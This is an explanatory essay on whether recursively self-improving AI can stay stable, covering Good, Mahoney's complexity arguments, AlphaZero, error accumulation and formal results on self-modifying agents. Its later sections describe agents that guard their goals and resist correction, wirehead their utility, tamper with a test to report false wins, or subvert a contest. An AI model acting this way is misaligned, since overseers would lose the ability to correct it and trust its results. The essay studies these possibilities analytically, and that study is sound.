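# Can a Self-Improving AI Gain Capability Stably, or Only by Selection or Small Steps?

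## What self-improvement and stability mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes improvements that leave it, or its next version, better at making further improvements. A successor is that next version, either a rewritten copy of the system or a newly built one. A lineage is a system and all the successors that descend from it.

Much of the writing about self-improvement concerns its speed, but a prior question is whether the process can remain stable. Changes to large, working software often break things. A system that rewrites itself a thousand times has a thousand chances to lose an ability or to start working toward something nobody asked for. Its stability depends a lot on how it chooses its changes. It might understand each change in advance and know why it will help. It might produce variants without knowing which are good and keep whichever score best,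 as biological evolution did in producing brains. Or it might change very little at a time and check every step. Sceptics of the first method, designed self-improvement, suspect that no real system can sustain it for long, and that capability can therefore grow stably only by selection or by small steps, if at all.

### Von Neumann's threshold and Good's explosion

The mathematician John von Neumann encountered the problem in the 1940s while thinking about machines that build other machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that assembles another machine must contain a full description of the product, plus rules for putting it together. So each machine should be simpler than the one that built it, and complexity should fall with every generation. Yet today's organisms descend from far simpler ones.

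Von Neumann concluded that the decline occurs only below a certain size. He could describe, on paper, an automaton that reproduces itself, which was enough to show that the decline is not inevitable. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes him as saying that building is "degenerative" below the critical size, but that above it, "if properly arranged", each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Von Neumann used "complexity" to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do more than the number of its parts. He guessed that the minimum size is in the millions of parts, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure complexity. A machine above the critical size can still build badly, so growth is possible but not guaranteed.

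The idea also comes from an argument by the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so if people built such a machine, it would be a better designer than they were. It "could design even better machines", which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not to begin within the twentieth century.

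If we accept the definition, the first step seems hard to reject, though Matt Mahoney challenged it outright in 2008. Good did not specify how large each improvement would be. If each machine improves on its maker by half as much as its maker improved on the one before, improvement never stops but the total gain stays small. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap with an explicit assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Under that assumption, a slight gain repeated often enough leads to superintelligence, a conclusion that does not follow without it.

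### Changing, improving, and improving the improver

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of self-change in programs. In self-modification, a program rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses do this to evade detection software, changing their code but keeping the same algorithm. In self-improvement, a program tunes itself, as when a genetic algorithm adjusts its settings against a known measure of success. The program gets better at its job, but the part that makes the improvements does not change, and returns diminish after the easy early gains. In recursive self-improvement, the program also gets better at improving itself. It could then repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one. Yampolskiy does not count adding memory as recursive self-improvement, but would count engineering a faster kind of memory.

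His example of a loop that fails to become recursive in this strong sense is an optimising compiler, a program that takes source code and produces a faster version of it. If the compiler is run on its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3% faster (the numbers are illustrative), and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The gains run out in general because each pass makes the compiler faster without making it better at finding improvements. It still applies the same optimisations, so the second pass can pick up only what the first missed or happened to expose.

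Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, draw the same line for current systems. They divide a learning system into a policy *h*, which does the task; an inductive bias *B*, the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as which training examples to use; and an update function *U*, the procedure that revises *B*. With a prime marking the next version, *A* the learning process, *E* new experience and *F* feedback on how earlier attempts went, one cycle is:

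*h′ = A_B(h, E)*

*(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F)*

The second line is the recursive one, because *U* appears on both sides: the procedure for making revisions produces its own replacement.

Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent could add a standing instruction to run the tests first, which changes *h*. It could change the rule by which it picks its own training examples, so that more of them involve missed tests, which changes *B*. Or it could change how it revises such rules, by searching over several candidates and trying each one instead of deriving a single rule from a count of failures, which changes *U*. Only an agent that makes this last kind of change meets their definition.

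A system can have this structure and still make no progress. For example, an agent could revise its *U* every night and get steadily worse at revising it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a criterion based on results. A recursive gain occurs when a system helps to build a successor for which the next improvement takes less effort, or for which the same effort produces a larger improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires a series of systems, each helping to build the next, in which these gains continue. A system could meet this standard without ever changing its own code, though the compiler fails it almost at once.

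The "self" in self-improvement is hard to define. Yampolskiy points out that if most of the code changes between generations, the code cannot be what persists, and it is more accurate to say that a system builds a different system that is better at the same goals. Today the "self" is mostly a laboratory, including its models, code and staff. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026, while people still chose the problems. The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore takes the whole research operation, including its human researchers, as its unit.

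### What has to stay stable

The "stability" of a self-improving AI can refer to its capabilities, its goals or its rate of improvement. Capability stability means that later versions do not lose abilities or break down. Goal stability means that they pursue the same objectives and respect the same limits as the first version. It is usually lost through drift, a gradual and unintended change in goals or behaviour over successive versions. Growth stability means that improvement neither stops nor accelerates out of control.

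A system can have one of these without the others. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it a little further on new examples to make it better at some job. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that this can weaken the model's safety behaviour even when the examples are harmless, so a model can keep its abilities while its limits weaken. Conversely, an agent that stores a new skill after every task can keep its objective but perform worse, because the accumulated skills interfere with finding the right one. A related, long-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cautions that forgetting a capability need not make a system less safe.

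The self-applied compiler keeps its abilities and purpose perfectly but stops improving. A lineage whose average score rises by the same amount each generation has steady growth on that measure, but it may be getting worse at poker as it gets better at chess. Yampolskiy uses this chess and poker comparison to argue that every change trades gains in some areas for losses in others, so none is strictly an improvement. If he is right, capability stability is always relative to some list of abilities, and the same lineage can look stable or unstable depending on which abilities are listed.

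Suppose each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink, and their sum never exceeds the first gain divided by (1 − *r*). The compiler's drop from 20% to 3% corresponds to an *r* of 0.15, so the total gain could not exceed about 23.5% (adding the gains rather than compounding them, for simplicity). If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, which is Good's explosion. Progress is steady only if *r* is exactly 1, so growth stability would be very unlikely if *r* were fixed.

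But *r* changes, and *Recursive Criticality* uses three quantities to describe how. Roughly, *r* rises with the gain that stronger AI feeds back into research, after losses along the way, and falls with "frontier hardness", the rate at which direct improvement becomes less productive as capability advances. The third quantity, the delay before an improvement returns as greater research ability, determines how soon the effect appears. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, because computing power, energy, data, experiments and human decisions can each limit it. They also give a reason to care about a runaway rate even if abilities and goals are preserved: people need time to assess one version and adjust the safeguards before the next arrives.

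The engineering sense of "stable" can mislead here. An engineer would call the compiler's loop stable because whatever enters it dies away, but for a lineage that is supposed to keep improving, dying away is one kind of failure.

### Three routes to the next version

A system that justifies its changes in advance works out that each change will help before adopting it. The strictest design is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), it may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, provided that it can first prove the rewrite beneficial. A less strict system could rely on the kind of understanding an engineer has, with a theory of why a design works and a prediction of what an alteration will do. If its reasoning is sound, a system that justifies its changes in advance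 never takes a bad step, but it has to understand something at least as complicated as itself. Yampolskiy writes that the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one.

Selection requires much less. The system produces variants and keeps those that score best, without needing to know beforehand which will. In biology, fitness means reproductive success, and for AI systems it is whatever determines how many descendants a version gets. Promptbreeder, an early example with language models that Pu and colleagues describe, evolves both the written instructions that steer a model on a task and the instructions for mutating them, but the procedure that governs the whole remains fixed. Selection can find improvements that nobody could have explained in advance, but it doesn't account for anything outside the score. Pu and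 colleagues point to work in which the scores used to accept updates rose while independently measured correctness fell.

The remaining route is to take small steps and check each one. Each modified version has to pass an acceptance test before it replaces the current one. Designers may also declare some properties invariants, which no permitted change may alter. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly modified program safe is easier than proving a completely new one safe, which would help when every new version needs its own proof. He compares the parts of a program that might have to stay fixed, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, to DNA that remains the same across related species.

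Yampolskiy raises the possibility that the space of designs contains local maxima, which are designs that any small change would make worse, even though much better designs exist further away. A lineage that changes only in small steps and never gets worse, even temporarily, would remain stuck at a local maximum.

Systems can combine these routes, and most of the interesting ones do. Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine as a kind of brute-force search. It considers possible programs more or less blindly and adopts one only when it has a proof, so it finds candidates by trial and judges them by reasoning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Sienicki and Sienicki discuss, a language model uses what it has learned about programming to propose changes to an algorithm. An automatic evaluator scores the results, and a search builds on them. Some of the algorithms AlphaEvolve improved are used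 in AI development. People supplied the objective and decided how results would be evaluated. If the improving system cannot influence the evaluation, it is an external check, like a proof checker or the rules of a game, and a proposal can pass only by meeting the standard that people set.

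## Whether a system can design something more capable than itself

Good assumed that a machine able to design machines could design one better than itself. On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. He asked whether anybody had a model of this happening, by which he meant a simulated world, however simple, in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, because they change agents at random and use an outside score to select which ones survive. He also ruled out agents that receive outside information on how to improve. He asked why anyone should believe that people were about to start the real thing if nobody could build even a toy version on these terms.

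He gave four reasons for doubt. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. And he knew of no non-evolutionary example, in people, animals, machines or software, of a system producing something more capable than itself.

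### Kolmogorov complexity and the log n bound

The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as *K(x)*, where *x* is the object encoded as a string of bits. A million 1s in a row have a very low *K*, since a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a million bits, because it has no pattern and the program must contain the whole record. Switching to another programming language changes *K* by no more than a fixed amount, however long the string.

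A program is also a string of bits, so it has a *K* of its own, and Mahoney's first argument follows almost directly from the definition. If program *P* outputs program *Q*, then *P* together with the instruction "run this" is a description of *Q*. The shortest description of *Q* cannot be longer than that, so

*K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c*

where *c* is the length of the instruction. *Q* might fill a thousand times as much disk space as *P*, but its complexity can be only slightly higher.

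Peter de Blanc showed that Mahoney's wording was wrong, because a machine can output one slightly more complex than itself. In his proof, a machine outputs a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its line of descendants never ends, and no two of them are identical. But there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first one. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, and the parent of the earliest such descendant has output a machine more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), replying on the list, called the proof correct but thought it missed the point, since a higher model number is not much of an improvement.

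In a paper later that year, which Yampolskiy summarises, Mahoney worked out how much such increases could add up to. He treated a goal as a function that scores every output. He defined a self-improving program as one that outputs a program that does better by that score, which outputs another that does better still, and so on without end. He proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

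The reasoning is short. To reproduce version *n*, you need version 1 and the number *n*. Run version 1 to get version 2, run version 2 to get version 3, and stop at version *n*. So

*K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c*

and writing down *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus some smaller terms to mark where the number ends. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, a million rewrites add about 20 bits, plus those smaller terms, to the shortest description of the system. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

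The bound holds only for a closed system, one that receives no data and has no source of true randomness. Anything that enters from outside must also be included in the description, and can add as many bits as it contains.

Mahoney soon noticed that his own definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more running time. He told Denis, another member of the list, about this in September 2008. The concession is larger than it looks, because extra running time can improve a program's output a great deal.

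### What the bound leaves out

McCabe objected that nobody wants complexity for its own sake. A billion PCs have a Kolmogorov complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, because "make a billion of these" is a short instruction, but nobody would call the two about equally useful. He added that any real device takes in a huge amount of complex input, so the theorem's closed system has little relevance to real machines.

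A better program can even be simpler than the one it replaces. A program that calculates eclipses from the orbits of the Earth and Moon is shorter than one that stores a thousand years of recorded eclipses, and only the shorter program can predict the next one. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) presents a formal model in which a successor can be less complex than its predecessor, because it may compress information that was scattered across several structures.

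The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. In *Complexity and Intelligence* he imagines a short program that defines an artificial biology, runs a competition among 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth) and prints the winner. The winner may be intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's, because the rules already determine who wins. Making a few million random changes to the organisms would greatly increase the complexity, but there would be no reason to expect a better result.

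Yudkowsky also rejects a more technical argument that raising a solver's complexity lets it solve more. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and a solver that gets this right for all programs up to a certain size must have a complexity of roughly that size itself. Yudkowsky calls the inference from this theorem to greater ability a non sequitur, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. Real solvers fall far below that limit, and adding "a bucket of random bits" would raise it without helping the solver at all. He does concede that a mind with no senses could never become better at mathematics than the largest civilisation that could arise inside a simulation, though no engineer will run into this limit.

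Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for running time. If two programs of the same length print the same answer, one after a century and the other after a second, they count as equally good descriptions of it. A system that finds the faster program and switches to it can produce the answer soon enough to be useful, but *K* does not measure this improvement.

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with a fixed computing budget can extract from data. In one experiment, they took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated every row 48 times by a rule that depends only on each cell and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once and had nothing left to learn. Under another, the results looked random and the models made no progress.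 Under a third, the models kept improving as they received more computing power. The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to apply. So a tiny program can generate a great deal worth learning, or nothing, even though *K* is low in every case.

The first argument holds only as a limit on the facts a system can learn. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a closed system cannot find out how it landed, and neither can any successor it designs, however clever. A self-improving AI would need observations and experiments to learn about the world. But a system can have a lot of information and still have worked out only a small fraction of what follows from it, and the theorem does not rule out improvement by working out more.

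### Whether the designer would already be as capable

Yampolskiy turns Mahoney's second argument into a proof by contradiction. Suppose that program R1 cannot solve problem X, but that it rewrites its own code and the new version solves X. The rewriting was part of the process that led to the solution, so R1 could solve X after all, which contradicts the first assumption. Therefore R1 cannot make any change that would let it solve X.

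The word "cannot" is ambiguous in this proof. If it means that R1 cannot solve X with its present code, then the later success contradicts nothing, because the code has changed. If it means that R1 cannot solve X by any course of action, including building something that can, then there is a contradiction, but only because the proof starts by assuming that R1 cannot build a solver, which is what it was supposed to establish.

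Suppose R1 needs ten hours to solve a certain kind of problem but has only one hour whenever such a problem comes up. It spends a free weekend looking for a faster algorithm, and its successor solves the problem in ten minutes. The successor meets the deadlines that R1 kept missing. It is harmless to say that R1 was "capable" of the ten-minute solution all along because it could find the algorithm, but that doesn't remove the difference in performance. Yudkowsky's comment on this style of argument is that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist", meaning that the ability to produce something capable is different from having its capabilities.

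Yampolskiy has a less formal worry that is harder to dismiss. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps no system is intelligent enough to understand itself. Understanding might also get harder faster than intelligence grows, so a system that fully understands itself at first could lose that understanding as it improves. Mahoney had listed some evidence against this. By his figures, the human genome holds about 10⁷ bits of information and produces a brain that can learn about 10⁹, so people's own "code" might be small enough for them to understand.

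A designer doesn't need to fully understand a new design if it has a good way to tell whether the design works. People develop aircraft and drugs that they only partly understand, and rely on tests to catch what they missed. Whether a system can design something more capable than itself therefore depends mostly on how well it can test the result.

### Testing above one's own level

Another member of the list, Stuart Armstrong, had proposed approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level, and ideas in the discussion included winning an election and producing a blockbuster film. Mahoney replied on 20 June that voters and cinema-goers judge these tests, and that together they are more intelligent than any one person. This leaves open who would judge something more intelligent than all of humanity. Yampolskiy agrees that testing intelligence above one's own level is an unsolved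 problem, and cites Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can tell what an arbitrary program does. He also cites Hugo de Garis's point that a system's top-level component judges everything below it, but nothing above it can judge whether a change to that component was good.

A formal model from ten years later shows how much depends on the test. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) considers a finite set of programs, each of which proposes other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program and switches whenever the proposed one has a lower score. A program's score is the average number of steps needed to get from it to the best program in the set. In an example with four programs, one proposes the best program three times out of four, so its score is 4/3. Another proposes all four equally often, and its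 score is 8/3.

The process scales well. In simulations with up to about a million programs, doubling the number of programs added only a roughly constant number of steps to the search. But Wang had to calculate all the scores beforehand, which he notes takes longer than going through every program to find the best one. Self-improvement is easy in this model because the hard part, calculating the scores used in the test, has already been done.

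Mahoney's same message also contained the best reply to his argument. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two random 1,000-digit primes on an ordinary computer, but anyone can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. A mathematician may take years to find a proof that a simple program can check once it is written out in full. On such problems, an agent can test another agent that is far more intelligent than itself.

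Mahoney tried to model this with an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself. The two play chess, and they agree that the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. He then raised several objections to his own proposal.

One problem was that the altered copy may not respect the agreement. It might, for example, kill its opponent after losing its queen. The test was supposed to measure chess ability, but it rewards survival, and an agent that can interfere with the result may find that easier than playing well. The duel lacks the external check it needs to prevent this.

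Another problem was that chess is finite, so agents that play perfectly cannot improve further. This is already true of draughts, which Yampolskiy gives as an example of a completely solved problem. A test that can grow, such as factoring larger and larger numbers, would avoid this limit. Mahoney objected that nobody has proved such problems to be hard. People believe that factoring is hard because many have tried and failed, so solving it shows only that the solver is slightly better than the people who failed.

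Problems that are hard in general still have easy cases. The subset-sum problem, for example, is to find numbers in a list that add up to zero. If the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is obviously no solution, and if it also contains −1, the solution is −1 and 1. Mahoney concluded that picking out hard cases takes as much intelligence as solving them.

This last step seems wrong. Multiplying two large random primes is easy, and as far as anyone knows, factoring the product is reliably hard. More importantly, the problems used to test a lineage do not have to be hard in any absolute sense. Comparing a successor with its predecessor is enough to show whether it can do something the predecessor could not do in the same time.

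Mahoney came close to this idea at the end of his message, where parent and child set each other problems of unknown difficulty and fight to the death over them. He objected that a randomly altered child is worse than its parent on average, and that the contest would not detect the difference well enough to make up for it. But a longer contest detects smaller differences. If the child must win at least 55% of 400 games, with no draws, a child exactly as good as its parent would pass about one time in 40, and one that wins only 45% of its games in the long run would pass fewer than one time in 20,000. Such a test may take a lot of resources, but it doesn't require a judge who plays better than the players.

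### AlphaZero

The 55% rule comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. A newly trained player replaced the current best one only if it won by that margin. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, starting from random play and knowing only the rules of each game.

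AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a search program explores possible continuations, using the network's outputs to decide which to examine. The search generally finds better moves than the network would pick without it. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices, and its estimates toward the actual result of the game, which the rules decide. The improved network guides the next search, so that search finds better moves too.

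This loop is a concrete answer to the claim that an agent able to produce a better agent would already be that good. With time to search, AlphaZero plays better than its network does alone. Training teaches the network to play some of those better moves without searching, so the next search begins from a higher level. The system never needs to contain the finished player in advance, except in the trivial sense that it can eventually produce it.

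AlphaZero passed the level of Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and that of Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second compared with about 70 million.

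AlphaZero is a nearly perfect example of the log *n* bound. Its training ran for 700,000 steps. If its random numbers came from an ordinary generator started from a short seed, you could describe the final network by giving the original program, the seed and the number of steps, and the number of steps takes only about 20 bits. Yet those steps led from random moves to superhuman play, so the bound is almost no guide to how well AlphaZero plays. Finzi and colleagues use the same example, noting that the trained network stores megabytes of information about chess that count as next to nothing in standard information theory.

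AlphaZero also bears on whether stable improvement requires selection. AlphaGo Zero compared versions of its network and kept the better one. AlphaZero dropped this step and continually updated a single network, and it still beat AlphaGo Zero. People designed the training procedure, but the improvement did not depend on random variants competing with each other.

It is debatable whether AlphaZero meets Mahoney's challenge. In the September exchange, he said he would not count machine learning, evolution, or human education as recursive self-improvement. He explained that the agents must know the goal from the start, be able to test their own progress, and use no outside information along the way. AlphaZero is machine learning, but it comes close to meeting all three conditions. It is not strictly recursive, however, because its learning procedure stays exactly as people wrote it.

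Its ability is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method works for all three games, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Skill at chess also has an upper limit, as Mahoney expected.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner. A language model that invents its own exercises has no guarantee that they will match its ability. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), the model will learn little from exercises that are too simple or too hard for its current level.

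### Mathematics and the limits of checking

Mathematics has no ceiling like the one in chess, and proof checkers provide a very good external check. These programs verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, though they could not find an interesting proof themselves. By late 2026, AI systems were proving open theorems and producing proofs that these programs had checked.

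This largely answers Mahoney's objection about testing. He included theorem proving in his list of suitable problems, but objected that a solution shows superiority only to those who had tried and failed. For a famous open problem, that group may include most of the specialists in a field over several decades, so a solution shows that a system can do something no human mathematician had managed. It does not measure the system's general intelligence. The stock of famous problems is finite, but the checker works just as well on problems nobody has looked at.

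The larger difficulty is that most AI research is unlike mathematics. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that a new training method will produce a more capable model. Yampolskiy mentions David Chalmers's related concern that the abilities we can measure and amplify may not correspond to the ability to design better software. For example, a series of AI systems could improve at proving theorems for many generations without getting better at building their successors.

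*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) offers a modern version of Mahoney's scepticism focused on this point. A successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs will, if training is perfect, be the same as its predecessor. Imperfect training will produce something different, but nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement. Proposing new code, proofs and designs now takes very little effort with AI, so the bottleneck becomes deciding which of them are good. If the same family of models both makes and judges the proposals, a rising score may mean only that the models agree with each other more.

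Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they do not think self-improvement is impossible. They use the term to mean building explicit structures, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing them against something other than the system's own outputs. The test can be a proof checker in mathematics, measured performance in engineering, or an experiment in science. They write that frontier AI systems, including Fable and Astra, already do some of this.

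They also distinguish two ideas that Mahoney's terms conflate. A system is autonomous if it needs little human help, and closed if nothing outside it can show that it is wrong. An AI that runs its own experiments could be fully autonomous without being closed. Mahoney asked for a closed system, and his doubts about such systems are partly justified. But an AI laboratory has computers to train each new design and tasks to measure it, and anyone trying to build a better successor would insist on using them.

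## How small errors add up over repeated rewrites

A system that can design a better successor once may still fail to do so a thousand times in a row. The argument for expecting failure has three premises: every rewrite carries some chance of doing harm, later versions inherit faults that look harmless, and, if each version tests the next, a faulty version will judge its successor less well than a sound one would. Yampolskiy combines these premises when he warns that bugs that do not affect performance are very hard to detect, so they can build on each other over the generations, much as mutations do in living things, until the system malfunctions, misjudges its successors or breaks down completely.

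Suppose a system's testing code counts any test that runs out of time as a pass. As long as every version is fast, nothing times out and the bug has no effect. Forty versions later, a rewrite makes the system hang on hard problems, and the testing code counts those problems as passed.

### A 1% risk, repeated

In the simplest model, each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping some property, such as an ability or a limit on behaviour, and a lost property is never restored. The property then has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rewrites and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, the chance of losing it in each rewrite would have to be about 0.01%.

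This leaves out nearly everything that engineers do about bugs. If a test catches nine out of ten harmful changes before the system adopts them, the risk per rewrite falls to 0.1%, and the chance of surviving 100 rewrites rises to about 0.90. This only delays the loss, because after 1,000 rewrites the chance is back to 0.37. Repair helps more. Even without the test, if there is a 20% chance at each rewrite that somebody notices the property is missing and restores it from an old copy, the lineage has the property about 95% of the time, however long it runs.

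The risk could also fall as the system gets better at making changes. If the first rewrite has a 1% risk of losing the property, the second a quarter of that risk, the third a ninth of the first, and so on, the property has a better than 98% chance of surviving forever. In general, if the risks are independent and no rewrite is certain to lose the property, its chance of surviving forever is above zero only when the risks add up to a finite total.

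So the argument depends heavily on the premise about faulty judges. Repair works in this model because the chance of noticing a loss stays at 20%. If that chance shrinks towards zero as faults build up, the property can be lost permanently. Goals are especially vulnerable, because a version that has lost a goal may have no reason to restore it. An archived copy does not drift, but somebody has to decide when to use it, and that decision is reliable only if the lineage's faults cannot affect it.

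### Agents that protect their goals

Goals might be safer than other properties, because a capable agent would want to guard them. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that changing its own software is a very sensitive action for an agent, because the change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, but a small accidental change to its goals could make it work against its present goals for just as long. In his example, a book-loving agent acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent would try to prevent this change, because the outcome would be terrible by its present goals.

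Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expected them to write out their goals, since designers may have left the original goals implicit in an algorithm, and future versions will need a record of what to preserve.

He allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function, which scores how desirable outcomes are, might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent might delete parts of its utility function to save storage if it never expected to need them. Or it might give itself a real desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at great cost, and reveal that desire to deter its rivals. He considered the first two unlikely. The third is easier to imagine, because an agent surrounded by rivals could serve its original goals this way.

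*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of the main claim. At each step, the agent in the paper takes an action in the world and selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. It can switch to any policy that has a name, such as any computer program. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step and slightly discounts future utility, multiplying utility *k* steps ahead by *γᵏ*, where the discount factor *γ* is a little below 1.

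The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its options, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways it could do so. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. They imagine one playing chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. Its best option is to set its utility permanently to 1, after which it has no reason to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its policy would never change. Every self-modification looks equally good to it, so it may pick a disastrous one by accident.

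A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its successor will behave. The value of a step is then

*Q = E[u + γV(π′)]*

where *E* is the expected value, *u* is the utility of the step, *π′* is the policy selected for the next one, and *V(π′)* is the value of the future under that policy, all judged by the present utility function. Suppose *π′* would act worse than the present policy in some situation that could arise. Selecting it would then lower *Q*, and the agent could do better by keeping its present policy. An agent that always makes the best choice therefore never selects such a successor. Its successor is also optimal, so the same reasoning applies to the next step and to every step after it. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where the agent modifies itself only if it gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues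 dropped this condition and showed that even modifications made out of indifference are harmless.

The theorem protects whatever goals the agent starts with, including mistaken ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they intended it to learn its goals gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. Finally, a realistic agent must predict everything its successor will do, but a system can hardly be expected to do that when it designs something more capable than itself.

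### Agents that are slightly imperfect

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to test mathematically whether an agent close to perfect would be close to safe. They considered four imperfections, each of limited size: the agent might not always choose the best action, its utility function might be slightly wrong, its beliefs about the world might be slightly wrong, or it might discount the future too heavily.

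The damage at step *t* is the value still attainable from then on that the agent would fail to get. If the agent has the wrong utility function, beliefs or discount factor, the upper limit on this loss is the same at every step, and the ability to self-modify does not raise it. An agent that chooses perfectly by its own standards never selects a successor that is worse by those standards, so the original error persists but does not grow.

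Imperfect choice of actions is different. Suppose that at the start, the agent's plans are worth at most *ε* less than the best possible plans. If it loses an amount *δ* at step *t*, discounting reduces this to *γᵗ⁻¹δ* from the point of view of the first step. That amount cannot exceed *ε*, so *δ* can be as large as *ε/γᵗ⁻¹*. Nor can an agent lose more than everything, which is 1/(1 − *γ*), the value of receiving a utility of 1 at every step. The most it can lose, on average over what might happen, is therefore

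*min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))*

With *γ* = 0.99, the future is worth at most 100. The table shows the limits on the loss for errors of 0.001. That figure is the value lost at the start in the first row, the largest error in the utility of any step in the second, and the largest error in the probability of any set of next observations in the third.

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 501 | Step 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
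| Imperfect choice of actions | 0.001 | 0.15 | 23 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 18 | 18 | 18 |

By step 1,147, the limit on the loss from imperfect choice reaches 100, and the agent may be achieving nothing. But a limit that stays constant can also be high. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs could lose 18 from the start, because small prediction errors multiply over a long future. Impatience can cause an even larger loss. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.999, which makes the future worth up to 1,000, but the agent uses 0.99. It would then prefer full utility for 69 steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for 69 steps and full utility forever after. Under the correct discount factor, it would lose about 867 by making that choice.

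Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that nearly reaches the limit for imperfect choice. With the numbers in the table, it chooses the right action for 1,146 steps, replacing its policy at each step, and then chooses the wrong action forever. Judged from the first step, this plan is almost perfect, because everything it gives up is so far in the future that it is worth less than 0.001.

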